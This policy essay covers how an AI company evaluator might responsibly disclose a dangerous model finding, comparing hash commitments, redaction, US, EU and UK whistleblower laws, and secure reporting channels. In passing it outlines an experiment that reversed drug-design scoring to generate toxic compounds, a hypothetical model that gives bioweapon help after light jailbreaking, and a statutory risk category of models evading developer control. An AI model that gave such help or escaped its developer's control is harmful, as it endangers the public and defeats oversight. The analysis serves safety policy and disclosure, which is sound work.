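Anthropic used hash commitments in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would be irresponsible. For some of the vulnerabilities, they published codes made with SHA-3, a standard hash function. One of these vulnerabilities is in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate. They wrote that a malicious user could write to memory on the host computer, but they did not name the product, and they gave a 56-character code for the withheld document.

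Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the affected party. Because the link replaces the code, anyone who wants to check the match will need a saved copy of the original page. A match would show that Anthropic had that exact document in April, but readers would have to test the vulnerability or ask the maintainers to find out whether it was real.

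The evaluator is in a worse position than Anthropic. Anthropic owns its documents, can keep them as long as it likes, and can publish them once the maintainers have fixed the software. A pathogen can't be fixed this way, so she could probably reveal the transcript she committed to only to an authority that can store it securely.

### What others have left out

A 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper on toxic molecules gave technical detail only up to roughly the test level. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues wrote it after Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about the misuse of AI for drug discovery. The company's chief executive was one of the four. A slide presentation by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduces the paper's opening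 page and describes how the paper came to be published.

The company's software for designing drug molecules normally rewards predicted activity against a disease target and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity as well, and steered the software towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their chosen score. These included VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the work took some programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody synthesised or tested the molecules, so the experiment is good evidence that people can easily redirect such software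 but weak evidence about any particular molecule.

The researchers published the purpose, an outline of the method and the total. They withheld details of the scoring, though the peer reviewers could see them. According to Ekins, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details than the researchers already had.

Those cuts couldn't remove the main idea, because the paper's warning was that somebody could reverse the scoring. A chemist with similar software could try it after reading one sentence. Scientists had faced a similar problem a decade earlier with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Still, officials took the warning seriously without the missing details. Ekins lists contact with the White House in March 2022, a phone call from the FBI, and a talk to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on chemical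 and biological weapons materials. On his closing slide, he nevertheless asks whether the paper should have been published at all. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the danger an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons people already have.

A redacted document is easier to trust if the writer explains what was removed. Section 112(k) of the US House of Representatives draft would let a developer remove information from the public version of its safety framework only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The developer would also have to describe "the character and justification" of whatever it removed. Section 111(e) has a similar rule for the reports that developers would publish with new models, and would require developers to keep the removed text for at least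 five years.

The draft treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for withholding information, which the Right to Warn letter does not, so a reader could learn whether a missing paragraph was valuable or dangerous. However, the company would both make the cut and write the justification, and it might get away with one like "technical details, removed for public safety". The Center's director could demand the unredacted version of an outside audit, but the draft does not as explicitly let the director demand the missing parts of a model report.

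An employee can use the same method without waiting for Congress. At the end of her report, the evaluator could list what she left out and why: forty transcripts, because their instructions might work, and a training appendix, because it is probably a trade secret and is irrelevant to the decision. The recipient would then know what to request and which items shouldn't be requested by email.

### Warnings without technical detail

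Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic gave no technical detail. It drew more than 125 million views on X, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

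Outsiders could confirm some of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quoted him putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* gave his figure as under 10%, which contradicts the quoted post. Either figure confirms that he shares the belief. Outsiders still can't check the private conversations, and nobody can test the forecast until it may be too late to act on it.

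According to Mint, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He worried about what the pressure to win would make companies do next. Hubinger then pointed to Anthropic's Risk Report, which acknowledges the concern but puts little weight on it for present models. A journalist could read that report, but Coxon had not named any test or decision to compare it with.

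He also left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, though people can also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

Coxon's statement still has some value. He was arguing about where the industry is heading, which people can debate without secret documents, and his posts gave attackers no help. The nearly 1,400 AI company employees who signed an open letter in July asking the US government to regulate AI made a similarly general case. But the evaluator knows about a particular study and a particular decision, and if she wrote as generally as Coxon did, she would leave out the details that somebody could check.

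### Whether less detail means less credibility

A company can easily dismiss a warning that comes without evidence, and a busy official may do the same. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos Preview. It published a 244-page system card even though the model was not generally available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the card's cybersecurity section did not include a count of newly discovered vulnerabilities, a list of their catalogue numbers, a breakdown by severity or a false-positive rate. The claim that the model had found thousands of such vulnerabilities appeared only in Anthropic's launch material. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify.

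The complaint is fair, but only some of the missing information was dangerous. A list of unpatched vulnerabilities could direct attackers to the products containing them, but a count or a false-positive rate could not. Anthropic's technical post did include some harmless numbers. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. In another test, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Readers can learn a lot about the model from that comparison, and it doesn't help anyone attack Firefox, whose developers had already patched those flaws.

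These are still the company's own figures. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reposted by OODA Loop). The evaluator should likewise include her totals and the outline of her test if someone on the recipient's side can understand them. Leaving them out would make her less credible and usually wouldn't make anyone safer.

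Transcripts add less credibility than people might expect, because anybody can fake one and an official without a biologist to consult can't tell a working protocol from convincing nonsense. Naming a specific record is riskier for a liar, because an authority that demands the record will soon find out if it doesn't exist.

That only helps if the recipient can make the demand. A journalist, who can't, has only the evaluator's word against the company's denial and might reasonably want more evidence. A hash commitment would help a little, and a second employee who had seen the same record would help much more. Publishing the transcripts might persuade more people than either, but it would also give them all the dangerous instructions.

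Sometimes the totals aren't enough. The manager might say that the graders passed 14 plans that would have failed in any real laboratory. To settle that, one or two qualified people would have to read a sample of the plans somewhere they could not copy them.

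## Which disclosures the law protects, and to whom

The evaluator in the hypothetical case could write a careful report without any transcripts and still lose her job for sending it. The law forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for making a protected disclosure, but whether her report qualifies as one depends mostly on where she works and who receives it. Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a model after a disputed threshold decision may not break any law.

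UK law protects reports about a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. California does the same for a narrow group of employees, and a pending federal bill would extend this across the United States. EU law protects employees only if they suspect a breach, but mishandling many of the dangers that would worry them breaches the AI Act.

### California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, calls this the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies. It also illustrates a gap in the protection with an example very close to the evaluator's case. In the example, internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, gives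 extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon, and the company releases it anyway. Section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government about this unless the release violated some law.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has partly filled this gap since 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules, in Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, apply to companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so an employee whose job is to run uplift studies almost certainly qualifies, though a colleague who trains models and happens to see the results probably doesn't.

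The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only some routes to that harm count:

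- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out some serious dangers. In criticising an earlier draft of SB 53, the think tank LawAI imagined tests showing that a model gives excellent guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted list omits conventional explosives too. The evaluator's own result is less clearly covered than it seems. Her novices did much better at one restricted task, and the company could say that this falls short of expert-level help with a weapon. But she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof that the company is wrong.

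She can also report that the company violated SB 53 itself, without having to show any danger. The statute requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to comply with its own published safety framework, and it bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company may have violated the statute if her manager ignored the framework's procedure when he recorded the threshold as not crossed. Section 1102.5 also protects a colleague outside the safety team who reports this, because it would violate state law.

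SB 53 protects disclosures to the state Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and nonprofits are not on the list. Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures. SB 53's whistleblower rules have no exception for trade secrets, but Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. The colleague outside the safety team should therefore be more careful about attachments than the evaluator.

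The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI). This immunity could cover the evaluator if she sent the training appendix only to report a suspected violation of SB 53 by the company, but not if she sent it with a report about a danger that broke no law. If she honestly thinks the company broke a law, she therefore has a strong reason to say which one.

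*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most states protect only reports of legal violations and names New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. Its statute, as quoted by LawAI, protects any employee in the state who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

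Federal whistleblower laws cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but none is specific to AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would create one. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety, and regardless of the employer's revenue or the size of its models.

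The bill would protect reports about violations of federal law and about security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It would also protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. For this last category, the employee would have to reasonably believe that the company failed to respond appropriately, not just that a danger exists. The evaluator's complaint fits this requirement because it is about a decision the company made.

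The test comes from the law protecting federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) think the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. A report of Coxon's fears about where the industry is heading might go unprotected for that reason. The evaluator has a particular model and a measured result, which makes the danger specific, though nobody can say how soon a malicious person would misuse the model.

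Bullock and Arnold describe a case that shows how much lower this bar is than California's. A company finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under commercial pressure, it releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents its test results in public. The federal bill would probably protect an employee who told a regulator about the danger. SB 53 would not protect her for reporting the danger unless she had reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. She might now be able to report the misrepresentation as a violation of SB 53, which California enacted after Bullock and Arnold wrote.

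The bill would protect employees who report outside the company to an appropriate regulatory official, the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to address the misconduct. Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media and watchdog groups would get no protection. That limits the spread of dangerous details, but employees could still send a transcript to any member of Congress, even one whose office can't store it safely.

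An employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away, or require an employee to go to arbitration first. But the U.S. Senate bill has no clause on trade secrets, and it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. This could leave someone unprotected if they report a danger that breaks no law. The existing trade-secret immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so the company could argue that disclosing its training appendix was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect the disclosure. A court might well reject that argument, since the bill's purpose is to let people report such dangers. Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to reports that the new law protects.

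An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would still have gone through a long dispute, and a specialist in a small industry may find it hard to return to the job.

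The bill has not become law. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so his attempt did not succeed. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

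The protections could also pass as part of the annual defence bill. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to that bill in June, and Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to the defence bill in November, including limits on chip exports. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

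### Section 113 of the draft Great American AI Act

Section 113 of the Great American AI Act, a US House of Representatives draft, copies most of Grassley's whistleblower bill, including the recipients, the remedies and the ban on waivers. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law related to AI. It omits failures to respond to a danger and security lapses, which Grassley's definition includes.

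Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b), which protects whistleblowers in the federal civil service. Paragraph (8) covers disclosures about violations of law and about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". On one reading, then, the draft protects reports about dangers that break no law, although paragraph (8) does not list dangers to national security.

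The best argument for this reading is that the reference would otherwise have almost no effect, and courts try not to treat words in a statute as useless. Paragraph (8) already protects federal employees, while Section 113 is about people who work for businesses. The argument against this reading is that paragraph (8) protects only disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private company's evaluator can't make a disclosure "under" it.

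The sponsors seem to read their draft narrowly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes Section 113 as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and doesn't mention dangers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also reads the section as covering only violations, and writes that Trahan's office has signalled it may fix the omission. This suggests the office doesn't think the draft already covers dangers. An employee would be unwise to risk her job by relying on the broader reading.

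If the reference does bring in dangers, it probably also brings in a limit. Paragraph (8) generally excludes a disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court read the first exclusion narrowly in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), a case about an air marshal who told a reporter about cuts to flight security. The Court held that "law" here means a statute, not an agency's regulation. The limit would therefore cover classified documents and some nuclear weapons data, which a statute restricts. It would probably not cover the evaluator's transcripts merely because they are dangerous.

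Bullock's main criticism is that the section adds little. Most of the relevant employees work in California, where state law already protects people who report violations, and the draft doesn't cover legal development work that could still endanger the public. He called Grassley's bill the gold standard. Representative Obernolte, who wrote the House draft with Trahan, had introduced the House version of Grassley's bill the year before.

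The draft could even reduce protection in California. For three years, Section 121 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office has said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to employers generally. SB 53's whistleblower rules might not survive, because they apply only to frontier developers, although a court could decide that they regulate employment and not model development. If the draft overrode them, the evaluator would lose her protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and would gain a second law, alongside Section 1102.5, that protects reports of violations.

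Section 111 of the draft partly addresses Bullock's objection. It would require large frontier developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so breaking a framework would break federal law and an employee could report it under Section 113. This would cover many disputes about thresholds, but it would work badly where a framework is too vague to break, and Stelling and colleagues found vague thresholds at many companies. Section 111 would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 113 has no expiry date, so employees could have permanent protection for reporting breaches of a duty that no longer exists. Bullock accepts that a flawed federal protection is marginally better than none.

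Since June, the draft's sponsors have split it into 11 bills and put the safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, as Saxena reported. By November, Trahan was reworking that bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. That would make SB 53's danger test more likely to survive. Lau and colleagues do not list a broader definition of an AI violation among the changes.

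### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum protections that each member state applies through its own law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of infringements of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on the same day, a year after those developers' duties began. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a complaint about an older model may come before the duties apply to it.

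The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through work. It is less clear how much the directive would help an evaluator who works in San Francisco, because she would need a member state's courts to protect her from an American employer.

A danger that breaks no rule does not count as a breach. But a breach can be either a plainly unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, and a reasonable suspicion of a potential breach is enough. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This duty makes it possible to report many dangers that would otherwise break no rule, because failing to manage them can itself be a breach. For example, a developer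 that released a model after misreading a biological uplift study may have failed in this duty. An evaluator would then report inadequate risk assessment and use the study as her evidence.

She could report inside the company, to the authority a member state has designated, or to an EU body, and she doesn't have to go to her employer first. Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies the same protection as those who report to a national authority. That covers reports to the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission and enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

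The directive deals with trade secrets more fully than any of the American laws or bills. Under Article 21, a person who meets the directive's conditions does not breach any restriction on disclosure if she reasonably believes that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing trade secrets under the same conditions is lawful. Article 16 forbids authorities to use or disclose those trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. Employers cannot use contracts to remove these rights. The directive does not change the rules on classified information.

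The necessity condition also encourages people to send less. The evaluator could easily justify disclosing the manager's note, but she would struggle to justify publishing forty transcripts when a named record and a summary of the test would be enough to reveal the breach. The condition was written to protect secrets, but in her case it would also guard against information hazards.

Article 15 protects people who go public in limited circumstances. They are protected if they have already reported to an authority, whether or not they also reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Authorities normally have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. People can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if they reasonably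 believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because it is colluding with the company.

A dangerous biological capability in a released model seems to pose a risk of irreversible damage. If the evaluator is right about the model, she may have a good case for going public immediately, but that is also when the details would most help an attacker. Article 15 allows public disclosure, but she would still have to prove that she had reasonable grounds, and Article 21 limits what she may include.

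### The United Kingdom

To be protected under Part IVA of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems. One is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger doesn't have to involve lawbreaking, reach a minimum number of deaths or arise in Britain. The law covers employees and many agency workers and contractors, whatever their job in the company.

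The word "likely" could be a problem for the evaluator. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), which concerned a likely breach of a legal obligation, an employment appeal tribunal held that the word means more probable than not. An AI company could argue that its model is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. The evaluator would answer that the statutory test is whether people are likely to be endangered, and that releasing a dangerous model endangers them even if no attack follows. Her argument seems stronger, but she would be testing it on an unfamiliar kind of risk.

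She also has to disclose information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required a disclosure to contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed problems. A statement that her employer "handled the evidence badly" might fail. An account that gives the date of the decision, the threshold and her objection would probably pass without transcripts.

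The conditions become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the company. A worker can tell her employer or a legal adviser fairly easily. To tell a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on a government list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit. Members of Parliament are on the list for any matter that another listed body covers. UK AISI is not on it, and no regulator on it has a general remit for frontier AI. The closest is probably the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplace safety and some dangers that work poses to the public. It could receive her report, but assessing a biological uplift study would be unusual work for its inspectors.

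She can still go to UK AISI or a newspaper under the rules for wider disclosures. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She must meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer or reasonably fearing retaliation if she does. This condition does not apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious." A tribunal deciding whether she acted reasonably would consider whom she told, and telling a government institute with specialist staff would seem far more reasonable than posting on X.

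Any part of a confidentiality agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure is void. The Act has no special rule for trade secrets. It doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which mainly matters for official secrets.

### Whether the safety institutes and the AI Office count

It is uncertain whether a report to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would be protected. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is plausibly "a federal authority" under SB 53, which doesn't define the phrase. It less clearly qualifies as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under Grassley's bill, because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Bullock describes as nonregulatory. The evaluator could reduce the risk by addressing her report to the California Attorney General now, or to a member of Congress if the federal bill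 passes, and asking that office to consult CAISI. The House draft would rebuild CAISI with regulatory powers, which would largely remove the doubt.

UK AISI is not a prescribed person, so anyone who reports to it has to rely on the rules for wider disclosures. It tests American companies' models, so a Californian evaluator may know and trust its staff, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports to a foreign institute. The EU AI Office has the clearest legal position of the three, at least for reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act.

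### The laws compared

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Danger that breaks no law | Permitted outside recipients | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**, in force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | State Attorney General; a federal authority, plausibly including CAISI | Contracts can't block protected reports; no trade-secret exception |
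| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, pending | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Regulators, law enforcement, US Attorney General, Congress; CAISI doubtful | Rights can't be waived; no trade-secret clause |
| **Section 113**, draft | The same | Probably not | The same, though the draft would give CAISI regulatory powers | The same |
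| **EU directive with the AI Act**, in force | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | No, but failing to manage a systemic risk can be a breach | National authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office; the public under Article 15 | Disclosure is lawful if reasonably thought necessary to reveal a breach |
| **UK Employment Rights Act**, in force | Workers, including many contractors | Yes | Prescribed persons; others, including UK AISI, on stricter conditions | Agreements can't block protected disclosures; no trade-secret rule |

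If the evaluator works in California, she should probably write to the state Attorney General. She is a covered employee, and she could say that the release poses a specific and substantial danger and that she suspects the company did not follow its framework, if she believes both. She would name the study and the release approval, give her totals, and leave out the transcripts and the training appendix. SB 53 would not protect her if she sent the same letter to a newspaper. A colleague on the training team who wrote to the Attorney General would have to rely on the suspected violation, because SB 53's danger test doesn't cover him.

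In Dublin she could send much the same report to the EU AI Office as a suspected failure to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. In London she could rely on the danger alone, but choosing the recipient would be harder. The safest first step there is to raise her concern with the company in writing, which she has already done. That also makes it easier to justify going to UK AISI next.

In a state that protects only reports of legal violations, an employee who reports a dangerous capability would have to identify a law the company had broken or hope that a judge would apply the state's common law, which often forbids firing someone for reasons that offend public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict how such a case will end.

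## Secure channels and cleared recipients

The law may protect the evaluator's job if she writes to the California Attorney General or the EU AI Office, but it doesn't keep her report safe once it arrives. The report's safety depends on the channel, meaning how the office receives reports, checks them and passes them to people who can act. The report can leak at any step, or sit in a queue while customers use the model.

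### Intake

In November 2025 the EU AI Office opened an online whistleblowing tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office has committed to certified encryption and to restricting which of its staff can see reports.

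Encryption stops outsiders from reading the report on its way to Brussels. It doesn't help if the evaluator's employer monitors the laptop she writes on, and it no longer protects the file once an official has opened it. She also can't tell from the word "certified" who holds the keys.

The tool accepts information in any relevant format, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), which is convenient for the sender but risky for this kind of evidence. On its page, the Commission invites supporting documents but gives no separate procedure for dangerous ones, so the evaluator could upload forty transcripts as easily as the manager's note. The Commission could add a question to the upload page about whether a file contains instructions that might work, with directions to describe such a file instead of sending it. This would take very little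 work and would probably prevent some accidents.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. Three staff members receive all reports and need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. People outside the EU can use it, but without EU protection from retaliation. AIWI gave the Commission some input on the channel's policies, so it isn't wholly independent, but it says it can't verify the protections in practice.

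The evaluator could easily pick the wrong form. The AI Office also runs a complaints tool, which requires identification and contact details and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If she used it by mistake, she would give her name and then learn that her complaint was out of scope.

In California, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let developers and the public report critical safety incidents (section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack). The form requires the same few facts as the one in the Great American AI Act draft, such as the date and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It suits hazardous subjects because it can be completed without a transcript. But a disputed threshold decision may not count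 as a critical safety incident, and SB 53's whistleblower rules don't name the emergency office as a recipient, so the evaluator would be safer writing to the Attorney General. The office was also slow to set up a way to report. An undated Mondaq guide, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says that it had published contact details but no official reporting system.

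Some evidence suggests that AI company employees want a clear place to report. In AIWI's 2025 survey of insiders at frontier companies, one respondent said a dedicated channel would be valuable if people could feel certain that using it was "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI quotes two respondents in its announcement and gives no sample size, so the quotations don't establish what share of employees know where to report.

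### Anonymous replies and proof of employment

An anonymous letter often fails because the official who reads it can't ask the sender questions. The EU tool has a secure inbox where the sender can read and answer the office's questions and follow the progress of her report without giving her name. If she stops checking the inbox, though, the office may have no other way to reach her.

The contents of a report can identify her even if the software doesn't. Perhaps only five people have opened the uplift study. Files often record their author's name, and a company can give each reader a slightly different copy, so that a quoted phrase shows whose copy leaked. Writing the facts in her own words removes most of these traces, but the company can still narrow its search to the five people who opened the study.

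The office also needs reason to believe that she works where she claims to. A rival company could invent a report, or a foreign intelligence service could pose as an employee and learn from the follow-up questions what the office already knows. Asking for a message from her work email address would alert her employer. The office could instead ask about a harmless detail that only staff would know, such as the title of the second section of the release approval, and check her answer when it obtains the document.

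Cryptography offers another way to check. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman invented the ring signature in 2001 with leaks of this kind in mind. The evaluator would sign her report using her own private key and the public keys of a group of colleagues. Anyone could then confirm that somebody in the group had signed it, but not who. Her colleagues wouldn't have to know about it, as long as they had published suitable keys. The group would need to be large, since the signer would be much easier to identify among five people than among 500. The signature would prove only that an employee wrote the report, not that she had read the study correctly.

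### Triage

Somebody then has to decide how urgent the report is. The EU AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it has the authority to handle the case, according to Pingen. It must give feedback within the Whistleblower Directive's usual three to six months.

Suppose the evaluator had used the tool on 3 March, when her manager recorded the threshold as not crossed. If both of the shorter periods had started that day, the office would have had until 12 March, the day the company released the model, to confirm that it had received her report. It would have had until 23 March to say whether it could take the case, and she might have heard nothing about the outcome before June. These are limits, and a good official would move faster, but limits this long suit an investigation into past conduct better than a decision about next week's release.

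Limited staffing may also slow the handling of reports. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit in Brussels had 36 people when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Few offices will have a biologist available to read incoming reports, so it helps if a report opens with the date of the decision and the text of the threshold. A lawyer can then see why the report matters before anyone has assessed the science.

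As in the House draft, California's statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but not those from the public. This is probably meant to spare the office a flood of complaints about chatbots, but it also lets officials ignore what other people report about a company. The same section sets no deadline for the Attorney General to look at an employee's report.

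### Who else may read the report

Under the need-to-know rule, each reader gets only what their task requires. A lawyer deciding whether the company followed its safety framework needs the manager's note and the framework. A biologist judging whether the model's plans would work needs a sample of the transcripts, and neither reader needs the training appendix.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports "related to internal use" of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect those reports from unauthorised access. This rule doesn't clearly cover an employee's report about a model the company has already released.

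The Attorney General and the emergency office may pass such a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Like the House draft's redaction rules, this requirement separates danger to the public from trade secrets, but officials only have to consider the risks. They could still send the transcripts to the Legislature, which has 120 members. The section doesn't require recipients to hold a clearance or have secure storage.

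The public can't obtain the evaluator's report through a records request. Counsel Stack's text exempts covered employees' reports, incident reports, and developers' assessments of internal use from the California Public Records Act. A colleague on the training team who reports a suspected violation isn't a covered employee, so his letter would be exempt only if another of the Act's exemptions applied.

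California's exemption doesn't bind federal agencies, so if the Attorney General forwarded the report to one, the federal Freedom of Information Act would apply. That law has exemptions for classified information and confidential commercial information, but no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy use an exemption for personnel matters to withhold data about explosives storage. An agency could probably still withhold the transcripts under exemptions that Congress wrote for other purposes, either as commercial information or, if they were in a law enforcement file, because releasing them could endanger someone's life.

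### Action and feedback

When the authority questions the company, it can expose the employee who wrote to it. If it first demands only the uplift study of 26 February, the company will look up who has opened that study. The authority could instead demand every biological evaluation since January and check that the study she named is among them. This hides her a little better and still makes it hard for the company to leave the study out.

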